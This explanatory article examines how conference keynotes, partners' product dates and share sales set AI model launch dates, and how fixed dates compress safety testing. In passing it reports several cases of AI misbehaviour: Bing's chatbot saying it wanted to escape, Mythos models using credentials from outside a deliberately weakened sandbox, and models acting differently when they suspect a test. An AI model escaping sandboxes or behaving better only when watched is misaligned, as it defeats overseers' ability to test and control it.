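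Anthropic and OpenAI again launched models on the same day, 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. All three models were cheaper alternatives to a flagship. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, took the timing as a sign of heated rivalry and described a price war for cost-conscious businesses. Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated the model.

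OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol only a week before replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay. If it had cared only about releasing the better model, it could have waited. Perhaps it had heard that Opus 5.5 was coming and didn't want Anthropic to have the week to itself. It could also have wanted to start earning money from a model it had finished. No public testimony distinguishes between these explanations.

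Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after OpenAI's DevDay. Google was taking part in the Trump administration's voluntary scheme for access to models before their release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and this may have influenced the date more than the DevDay keynote did. Engadget's coverage included test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, so Google had begun preparing the launch before DevDay, and outsiders had probably been using the model before the announcement.

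### How often chance would do the same

Companies that launch a lot of models will sometimes launch them on the same day by accident. Take two developers that each launch 15 models a year and choose their days independently. With 250 working days in a year, each launches on 6% of them. Both therefore launch on 0.36% of days, and the expected number of shared days is

15 × 15 / 250 = 0.9 a year.

If neither ever launches on a Monday or Friday, only 150 days are left, and the figure rises to 1.5.

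OpenAI's own list of releases shows that 15 launch dates a year is a sensible assumption for that company. It released new models on five of the 88 weekdays from July to October 2026 (9 July, 3, 22 and 29 September, and 26 October), a rate of about 14 a year. All but the last fell between Tuesday and Thursday. If Anthropic launched equally often, the two companies would launch on the same day by chance an average of 0.8 times a year, or 1.3 times if both launched only from Tuesday to Thursday.

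In 2026, they shared at least two launch days, 5 February and 22 September. If they share an average of 0.8 launch days a year, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 19%. If the average is 1.3, the chance is 39%. If Anthropic launches only ten models a year, these chances fall to about 11% and 25%. Two shared days in a year are therefore at most mildly surprising.

Shared launch days are even less surprising when more companies are included. Four developers form six pairs, and if each developer had 15 launches a year, chance alone would produce more than five shared launch days a year across those pairs.

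The same reasoning applies to conferences. Suppose a launch counts as suspicious if it falls on the day of a rival's keynote or on the working day before or after. Each launch has a 3/250 chance of falling in that window by accident. The chance that at least one of 15 launches does is 1 − (1 − 3/250)^15, or about 17%. The next table gives the chances for other numbers of launches and for a wider window of three working days on either side. The rows based on OpenAI's list use the list's 88 weekdays instead of a full year.

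| What counts as an announcement | Number | Within one working day | Within three working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, assumed rate | 15 a year | 17% | 35% |
| New models on OpenAI's list | 5 in four months | 16% | 34% |
| Everything on OpenAI's list | 8 in four months | 24% | 48% |
| Announcements of any kind, assumed rate | 100 a year | 70% | 94% |

The eight entries on OpenAI's list include a voice model for developers and free access for academic researchers. The list leaves out most of what a company announces, such as takeovers, partnerships and teaser videos. A large developer could therefore plausibly make a hundred announcements a year, although nobody has published a proper count.

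These percentages determine how strongly a coincidence suggests deliberate timing. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that OpenAI always targets a certain keynote and that it ignores the keynote completely. If OpenAI then launches a model within a day of the keynote, that person should raise the probability of targeting from 50% to about 85%, because targeting makes the match certain and chance produces it 17% of the time. If OpenAI instead announces a takeover, and any announcement would have counted, the probability should rise only to 59%, because chance produces a match 70% of the time. The io purchase is evidence of this second, much weaker kind.

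Such a calculation is fair only if the person making it chose the keynote before looking for a match. Over the ten developer conferences from 2023 to 2026 counted earlier, each with three rivals launching 15 models a year, chance alone would produce about five cases of a rival launching within a day of a keynote. The actual number should be lower because developers launched fewer models in 2023, but a writer could still easily have picked the most striking case and written an article about it.

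The hour of a launch can be better evidence of deliberate timing than the day. If two companies launch on the same day, at random times within eight working hours, the chance that they launch within an hour of each other is about 23%. At 0.9 shared days a year, a given pair would do so about once in five years. On these assumptions, the launches of 5 February 2026 look suspicious. But if both companies prefer the same three hours of the morning, as two companies in San Francisco with the same reporters to brief might, the chance rises to 56%. If they also both prefer midweek, they would launch within an hour of each other by chance nearly every year.

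### Choosing the cases, and causes in common

The nine cases are well known because reporters found them striking. Nobody keeps a list of the keynotes that rivals left alone, so the share of opportunities that companies use is unknown. Google's I/O 2025 might belong on such a list. On the eve of the conference, a BGR writer looked for an OpenAI event and found none. But OpenAI had added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and released a programming agent during the previous week, and he suggested that these might be attempts to win developers over before Google spoke. He also considered that OpenAI's development schedule might leave no room for launches made purely for marketing. A busy company will almost always have done something between the week before a rival's event and the day after it.

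Argon's wider release in October came one day after Meta announced a frontier model called Muse Wonder Full, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Argon*. Both of Argon's dates therefore came a day after a rival's big announcement. Yet The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* attributed the wider release to the ground Google had lost to OpenAI and Anthropic over several months, a reason that would have applied equally a week earlier or later.

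The calculation also assumes that companies choose their days independently. Their choices overlap even when they ignore each other, because several developers hold their conferences in May and everyone avoids public holidays. If two developers each made their 15 launches in the same half of the year, they could expect 1.8 shared days instead of 0.9.

Sometimes one event gives two companies a reason to launch in the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI had both bought advertising for the Super Bowl, which took place on the Sunday after their launches of 5 February 2026. Such an advertisement does more good if viewers have a new product to try. In September, each company had enough reason to release a cheaper model around the 22nd without knowing the other's plans. Both faced cheap competition from Chinese models and were under pressure to show a return on very large investments. Anthropic also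 expected to list its shares within weeks, and OpenAI had a conference the following Tuesday.

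## Partners' product dates

When another company builds a product around a developer's model, that company often picks the launch date. The partner may make phones, run a search engine or rent out models to businesses over the internet, and it brings the developer money or users. Because the partner has its own customers, suppliers and advertising, the developer has less freedom over timing than it does when a rival holds a keynote, which it can ignore.

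### How a partner's calendar reaches the model

Hardware has the longest timetable. Suppose a phone goes on sale on 20 September. Factories have to install its software weeks earlier, and before that the maker freezes the software, accepting only urgent fixes. If the freeze falls on 1 August and the maker needs six weeks to fit the model into its software, the developer has to hand over a near-final checkpoint by 20 June, three months before the phone goes on sale. If safety testers find a fault on 10 July, they can still ask for more training, but the maker may then have to redo part of its own work.

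A phone's release date constrains the developer more when the model is stored on the phone, because the model freezes along with the rest of the software. If the model runs in a data centre, the phone needs only a working connection to it, and the developer can keep fixing the model until the first customer uses it. The phone's own software is also less final than it used to be, since the maker can send out an update on the first day or add a missing feature months later.

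A contract may also tie payments to milestones, such as delivering a version that passes the partner's tests by a set date. If those tests cover speed, cost and accuracy but not dangerous capabilities, a developer can meet the milestone with its safety work unfinished. Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and Google have not published the delivery dates or penalties in the contracts behind the products described below, so any claim that those contracts created pressure is an inference.

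Joint publicity works more simply. Once two companies have agreed to announce something together, neither can move the day without the other's consent.

Cloud platforms, which let businesses use many developers' models through one account, also need time to copy a model to their data centres, connect it to their billing and filters, and reserve computing capacity. A developer that promises the model on several platforms on the same day must give them all the same checkpoint beforehand, and a late safety repair means replacing it on every platform. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 4 September that Microsoft had launched GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, its platform for businesses. That was a day after OpenAI's own launch, so Microsoft must have started preparing earlier, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI chose the date to suit Microsoft. A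 model can also reach some platforms later than others. Microsoft, for example, did not offer Grok 3 until about three months after xAI launched it.

### Who can stop the launch

When one company builds the model and another ships it, the developer decides whether to hand over the model, and the partner separately decides whether to put its product on sale.

In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose procedures the two companies established in 2021. The board has to review any model that reaches agreed levels of capability, either before its first release or before one of the companies builds it into a product. Staff prepare documents for the board on the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they have done about them. GPT-4 went through this review. Microsoft then does its own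 review of the model inside the finished product, which can have protections that the bare model lacks, so on paper a Microsoft product with a powerful new OpenAI model needs two approvals.

A developer's control over a model in a partner's product depends largely on who runs the model. When Apple's assistant Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI's service answers it, so OpenAI can change or withdraw the model. Microsoft, however, had OpenAI's models on its own computers. A developer in that position can object, and perhaps go to court over the contract, but it can't switch the model off itself.

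A safety board can also review only what people bring to it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said that Sam Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she said no. This is one witness's account, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI released the model without review.

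### GPT-4 inside Bing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, had been using an early version for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). In effect, GPT-4 had launched by 7 February, on a date Microsoft chose and under Microsoft's name.

Both OpenAI and Microsoft had tested GPT-4 before Bing's users got an early version. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before its own release in March, but the last five weeks of that work came after Bing's users had the model. Microsoft (2023), in a document on its safety work for the new Bing, wrote that its work with GPT-4 began months before the March release. According to its summit paper, Microsoft first red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI. Experts from several fields then attacked the complete chatbot in numerous rounds before the preview opened. Other testers used it as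 ordinary customers would, to find problems that arose without a deliberate attack. Microsoft also developed measurements for harmful answers, claims without support in a source, and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased model, whose answers were inconsistent. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. If the report is right, OpenAI could advise on the launch date, but its partner made the decision.

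Microsoft opened the chatbot as a preview with a waiting list. On 15 February, Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that people had started to get access that week and that the launch demonstration had been full of errors. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also described future events in the past tense, couldn't answer basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong.

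Its behaviour in long conversations attracted far more attention. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project, and that it wanted to escape from the search engine and was in love with him.

After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". The company thought very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering. It also said it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

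Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Five turns was a third of the length at which the company had found the problems. The fix was crude, but Microsoft could make it within two weeks of the launch because it didn't require retraining the model. Microsoft also used filters to block some answers and gave the model standing instructions with each conversation. Later it added examples from continued red-teaming to the data it used to improve the system.

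Microsoft defended the early release as a way of learning. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, who told Axios that February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The Decoder found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, but also saw a case for developing such models with the public. The waiting list supports Microsoft's argument, since it limited the number of users while the company found the worst faults. But the argument is weaker because the public was not the first to find them.

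It is hard to say how much the launch date contributed. Microsoft held its event a day after Google announced Bard, and both companies clearly wanted to be early, but no public internal schedule shows that testers asked for more time. Testers also didn't need weeks to find the fault in long conversations, since one person can type 15 questions in an afternoon.

### The trial in India

Some of Microsoft's users in India had already run into the same behaviour. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* dates a trial there to the end of 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users seemed to have met the strange chatbot months before Roose did. Semafor found their complaints on a Microsoft forum. One user reported that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The forum's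 customer service representative didn't seem to know what they were talking about and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that what it learned had helped with the new Bing.

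That statement explains how the trial began but not which model people were using by the end of 2022. The model matters because GPT-4 was subject to review by the joint safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval and that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. According to the same insider accounts, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

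In June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. The company later corrected this, acknowledging that small tests in late 2022 had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, which the board hadn't reviewed beforehand. So some people outside the two companies were getting answers from GPT-4 months before OpenAI released it.

Outsiders can't know whether a review would have stopped or changed the trial, but Microsoft could start without one because it had the model and the users. The trial also weakens the idea that Bing's testers simply ran out of time, because by February 2023 complaints on Microsoft's own forum had described the problem. A later launch would have helped only if somebody had read them.

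### Apple's phones and the late Siri

Apple dealt with an unfinished feature differently. It sold the phone on time and left the feature out.

On 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Apple promised tools for editing text and generating images, a way for Siri to pass questions to ChatGPT, and a more personal Siri. According to Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri*, Apple gradually released the other features in 2024 and 2025, but not the more personal Siri, which was supposed to understand what was on the user's device and carry out tasks in apps.

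Apple added ChatGPT to iPhones in December 2024, using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May. Apple's December date therefore can't have shortened the model's testing before launch. OpenAI may have wanted a new model to show alongside the partnership, since GPT-4o came out four weeks before Apple's June conference, but this is a guess based only on the two dates.

Apple developed the personal Siri itself, using its own models. It promoted the feature with the iPhone 16 in September 2024, then admitted the following March that it would take longer. Buyers sued, arguing that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that did not yet exist (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* (Gioino, 2026) describes the claims as false advertising and unfair competition. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting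 fault.

According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026), the settlement covers the iPhone 16 models and two older ones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Owners would receive $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claimed. By 21 November 2026, lawyers expected payments of at least $61 per phone, with final approval due in 2027 (MacRumors, 2026). At $61 each, the money would cover at most about 4.1 million phones. Apple's annual sales exceed $400 billion, so the $250 million settlement is less than a quarter of an average day's sales.

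Besides the settlement, Apple was still fighting a separate case brought by investors in May 2026, according to The Next Web. The damage to its reputation is harder to measure. *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple's Mike Rockwell was still explaining the new Siri's delay to the public in June 2026. Meanwhile, iPhone owners who wanted a capable assistant had got used to opening ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

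Apple delayed the new Siri without delaying the phone. It could do so because most people buy an iPhone for other reasons, and it could send them the new Siri later. Microsoft couldn't have done this with Bing in February 2023, because without the chatbot there would have been little to launch. A developer therefore has more room to delay when its model is one feature among many than when the model is the product, provided the partner hasn't advertised the feature yet. Apple's settlement with buyers covers purchases from the day it announced the personal Siri, more than three months before the iPhone 16 went on sale. If Apple had waited to announce the feature until it worked, the delay would have cost it some sales, but buyers would have had no promise to sue over.

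Apple finally built the new Siri with Google's help. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the two companies were in early talks about a custom version of Gemini. In January 2026, they announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's models and cloud technology, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026). The companies said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud, so Apple should have much of the practical control over when customers get a new version.

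Apple presented the result on 8 June 2026. Craig Federighi, its head of software, discussed Apple's collaboration with Google at a press briefing that afternoon (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Developers got a test version, which misunderstood some non-American accents and wouldn't answer questions about the user's activity even though it had access to the health data. Apple had 14 weeks to work on such faults before it released iOS 27 to everyone on 14 September (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*). Customers had waited two years and three months since the first announcement.

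Apple normally releases its new iPhone software in September, so Google must have known roughly when the model had to be ready. The new Siri came out on schedule even though Google missed its own June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer. Apple was evidently not waiting for that model. A custom version would explain this, because Apple could settle on one checkpoint while Google kept changing its public models. Such a version needs its own safety tests, but neither company has said how long those took or what Google would have owed Apple for a late delivery.

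## Funding rounds and stock market listings

When a company sells new shares, it gets the price investors will pay on that day. If it launches a better product a month later, the shares may rise, but the buyers get the gain. A developer with a strong model nearly ready therefore has a reason to launch it before the sale. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in November 2026 at $83 each. A price 5% higher would have raised about $4 billion more.

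The public launch matters less in a private funding round, because the developer negotiates with a few large investors and can show them the model in confidence. For example, Bloomberg reported a valuation of about $150 billion for OpenAI on 11 September 2024. OpenAI launched o1-preview the next day, and announced on 2 October that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors had nearly settled the price before the public could use the model, though they may have seen it themselves by then.

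Fundraising can also delay a launch. If a model causes serious harm while investors are deciding, they may pay less or walk away, so a cautious developer might hold a risky model until it has the money. Disclosure law strengthens this incentive when a company lists on the stock market. Any company that wants to start selling shares on Wall Street has to disclose potential risks to investors, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Buyers can sue if the listing document is misleading or leaves out something important. After a bad incident, the company may have to amend the document and give investors time to read the new version.

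Which effect is stronger depends partly on how close the share sale is. A developer that launches three months before it can show investors revenue and has time to fix any faults. One that launches in the last two weeks gets the publicity but has little time to fix problems.

### From filing to first trading day

A company that wants to list in the United States through an initial public offering (IPO) writes a registration statement called a Form S-1. It can first send a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, whose staff may ask for changes. Each later step in the process sets a date.

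| Step | What the company does | Anthropic's date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Sends the SEC a draft | 1 June |
| Public filing | Publishes the document, including its finances and risks | 26 October |
| Investor meetings, or roadshow | Presents itself to large investors while its banks collect orders | 10 November at the earliest |
| Pricing | Agrees the final price with the banks | 18 November |
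| First trading day | Sees its shares trade on the exchange | 19 November |

Anthropic sent the SEC five confidential amendments before filing publicly, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The SEC requires a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before the roadshow, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The earliest date in the table is based on this rule.

The accounts a company uses for a stock market listing also go out of date. Anthropic's June figures would generally have become too old on 13 November, according to National Law Review, but the company added its third-quarter results on 2 November. It could then have waited until about the middle of February before needing newer ones, so the accounting rules didn't force it to list in November.

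The law also requires a company about to list to avoid statements that might count as promoting its shares, with some exceptions. Rule 135 of the Securities Act, for example, allows short announcements. Anthropic (2026) used this rule to announce its confidential filing in a few sentences. It stated that it had not yet set the price or number of shares and was not offering securities for sale.

A developer preparing to list its shares can generally still launch products. Rule 169 lets it keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives its customers, but doesn't protect forecasts. Launching a finished model is therefore legally safer than promising one for next month, as Google did at I/O.

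### The launch of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on Monday 9 November, the day before the roadshow could begin. Approved organisations also got Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic had good commercial reasons to want a better model that month. A week earlier, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) had reported that the company's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss in the third quarter. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, which the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz also thought the company had struggled against OpenAI over the summer.

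Price was another weakness. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* cites data from the payments company Ramp, released in August, showing that Anthropic's most expensive model accounted for only 11% of spending on its models. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also claims that the new models answer up to 30% faster. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than before in early testing. Anthropic maintained that they were just as robust.

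Investors presumably liked all of this, but Anthropic would have wanted to win back customers even without a listing. At the end of June, it still held about $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since it was founded, according to the filing that Mowshowitz quotes. Contracts worth $895.4 billion, mostly stretching over many years, gave it a reason to raise much more, but did not prevent it from waiting a few weeks.

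When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange, investors wanted more shares than it had planned to sell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares from the company and its existing shareholders at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The next day they set the price at $83, and they sold 980 million shares. Orders had reached about six times the number of shares available, according to an analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion.

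Nobody can say how much of that demand came from Fable 5.2, because the third-quarter accounts had also been available to investors for two weeks, and Anthropic had launched another successful model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

### Longer testing, without a figure

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at the company, said Anthropic had responded with "lengthier testing periods" for the new models and more kinds of tests. "Pacing is not like pausing," she told reporters. Hindustan Times does not give the length of the testing period, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones.

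The launch dates don't show the extra time either. About twelve weeks passed between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in early September, but only nine or ten between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Penn could still be right, because Anthropic may have had a near-final checkpoint sooner this time. The June launch also ran into US government restrictions, which could have disrupted the timetable for Fable 5.1.

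In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, an engineer had Fable 5.2 design an operating system, and the model worked on it around the clock for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Some usable version therefore existed more than a week before the launch. The demonstration wasn't a safety test, and the engineer may have used an earlier checkpoint than the one customers got.

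Help Net Security reports that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities among the contents of the system card. Penn added that the US government had reviewed the models and given feedback. None of these accounts gives the date an evaluator received the model. Even approximate dates would show whether the evaluators had more time than the one to three weeks allowed for the earlier evaluations that miclchen listed.

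Anthropic did publish results from one of its new tests. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had scored 3.3%, so Anthropic had already made most of this improvement by September.

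Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, running the same tests for another month won't show how it behaves otherwise. The company would need different evidence. It says it also used monitoring during training, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

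### What Anthropic told investors

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. The company warned that new models might arrive so quickly that it wouldn't have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Part of the reason is that its own models now help with its research. It also told investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after launch and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

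Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic refusing to slow down alone. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. It also claimed it would lose to its rivals if it couldn't get AI to do much of the work of building the next AI. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

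These passages are good evidence that Anthropic considers a shortage of testing time a real possibility, but they do little to show that it happened with Fable 5.2. Lawyers include long lists of risks to protect a company from later lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are common.

New shareholders have little power to demand an earlier launch. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the people it affects as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. Public shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay staff in shares or raise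 more money.

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Anthropic now has to report earnings every quarter, and early shareholders will become free to sell in stages around its first reports, according to The National. Management will also want good news on those dates, which will regularly test Amodei's promise.

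### OpenAI in the same weeks

OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027 but was still raising money privately. On 29 September, the day OpenAI held DevDay and launched GPT-6.1 Sol, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 10 November, Pereira's *Anthropic cuts prices as Fable, Mythos 5.2 go live*, in Gulf News, had reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, one day before Anthropic priced its shares.

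OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Bloomberg's report, so fundraising evidently didn't make the company launch everything it had, even though any of these launches could be described as an attempt to impress investors. Fundraising may even have contributed to the cancellation, since another public incident during the talks would have hurt the company, but there is no public evidence that investors influenced the decision.

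The size of Anthropic's listing may affect OpenAI's plans. *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, said it increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly.

### Did the financings set the dates?

A financing lasts for months, so a company that launches models often will nearly always launch some of them during one. Between its confidential filing on 1 June and its first trading day 171 days later, Anthropic launched at least six models: Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Had it chosen the six days at random, the chance of at least one falling in the last ten days before trading would have been

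1 − (1 − 10/171)^6, or about 30%.

The chance of a launch in the 24 days after the public filing is about 60%. For the three Fable launches alone, the chance of one in the last ten days before the listing falls to about 17%. A flagship launch that close to the listing is therefore only slightly suspicious.

Reporters had linked Anthropic's model launches to its IPO much earlier. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* (Constantin, 2026) described the 9 June launch in its headline as coming "days before a potential record IPO", but the shares began trading more than five months later.

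9 November is a closer match for the start of the roadshow, but Anthropic controlled both dates. Its public filing on 26 October set when the meetings could begin. It might have launched Fable 5.2 in time for them, or it might have filed once it knew roughly when the model would be ready. The launch and the roadshow could also have landed in the same fortnight because a company with important news would rather avoid the American midterm elections on 3 November and Thanksgiving on the 26th.

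People inside OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal about a disagreement over GPT-5.2's release date. Nobody has given a comparable account of Fable 5.2, and Penn discussed how long Anthropic tested the model but didn't explain why it chose that Monday. The claim that the listing set the launch date still rests on the timing and on journalists' phrases such as "ahead of IPO". Claims that fundraising set the dates of OpenAI's launches in 2024 and 2026 rest on the same kind of evidence.

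## How a fixed date squeezes safety testing

When a project with a fixed end date runs late, the last task is usually cut short. For an AI model, that task is the conclusive safety testing, which can't begin until a near-final checkpoint is ready. The effect on testing is much the same whether the date was set by a conference keynote, a rival's launch, a partner's new phone or a share sale.

Suppose a developer plans to finish training on 1 April and launch on 29 April, which gives the testers 28 days. In March a training run crashes, and then engineers find that the newest checkpoint has become worse at arithmetic, so they need two more weeks. If management keeps the launch on 29 April, the testers have only 14 days, even though nobody decided to halve the safety testing. If the expected tests and repairs take three weeks, the testers had a week to spare under the original plan and are now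 a week short.

Safety testing seldom gains time when development runs ahead of schedule, because engineers can always spend another week improving the model and have a commercial reason to do it.

### Schedule risk

Slack is based on the expected time, so it doesn't show how likely the work is to overrun. Schedule risk does. It is the probability that required work is unfinished on the date:

P(T > D),

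where T is the time that testing and repairs turn out to need and D is the time available. D shrinks when training runs late. T is uncertain because it depends on what the testers find.

For example, if T has a 30% chance of being two weeks, a 40% chance of three, a 20% chance of five and a 10% chance of eight, its average is 3.6 weeks.

| Testing window (D) | Slack | Schedule risk |
|---|---|---|
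| 8 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 0% |
| 5 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 30% |
| 2 weeks | −1.6 weeks | 70% |

A manager who plans around the average would allow four weeks, and three in ten launch dates would arrive before the work was finished. A few bad findings cause most of these overruns, and extra time matters most in those cases.

A company can also reduce its schedule risk to zero by requiring less testing, so the figure is meaningful only if the company listed its required tests before it knew how little time it would have.

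### Three worked examples

The numbers in these examples are invented and serve only as illustrations.

Suppose a developer has to complete four tests before launch, and each has an 80% chance of finishing in time. If delays to the tests are independent, the chance that all four finish is 0.8^4, or 41%. Each team leader can honestly report that their test will probably be done, but the company will probably reach the launch date with at least one test unfinished. For a 90% chance of finishing all four, each test would need a chance of more than 97%.

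Real tests aren't independent, because a late checkpoint or a shortage of computing capacity delays all of them. This makes it more likely that they either all finish on time or all run late. If they always finished on time or ran late together, the chance of finishing all four on time would be 80%. For a real launch, the chance is probably between 41% and 80%.

The second example concerns rare failures. A model does something dangerous once in 1,000 trials on average, and the testers can run 1,000 trials a week. The chance that they see the failure at least once in n trials is

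1 − 0.999^n.

Suppose a model fails in an average of one in every 1,000 conversations, and testers can run 1,000 trials a week. In three weeks, they have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. In one week, they have a 63% chance, so cutting the window by two thirds raises the chance of missing the failure from 5% to 37%. After launch, it would occur about 1,000 times in every million conversations.

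If the trials are automated, a developer can make up some of the lost testing by running three times as many at once. That works less well when people have to do the testing, or when nobody yet knows what to look for. Windows Central quotes someone familiar with the work as saying that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months in. Testing that lasted a week or two would have ended long before that, though this is one anonymous account and it doesn't establish whether a larger team would have found them sooner.

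In the third example, testers have seven days. On day five they find a fault that will take ten days to repair and retest, so the repaired model will be ready on day 15, eight days after the launch date. The company can delay the launch, restrict the release so that fewer people can reach the fault, or launch on time with the fault.

A short testing window can leave engineers too little time to fix the faults that testers find. If a fault takes ten days to repair, a company with a 28-day window can still launch a repaired model on time as long as testers find the fault by day 18. With a seven-day window, the company can't repair it before launch even if testers find it in the first hour.

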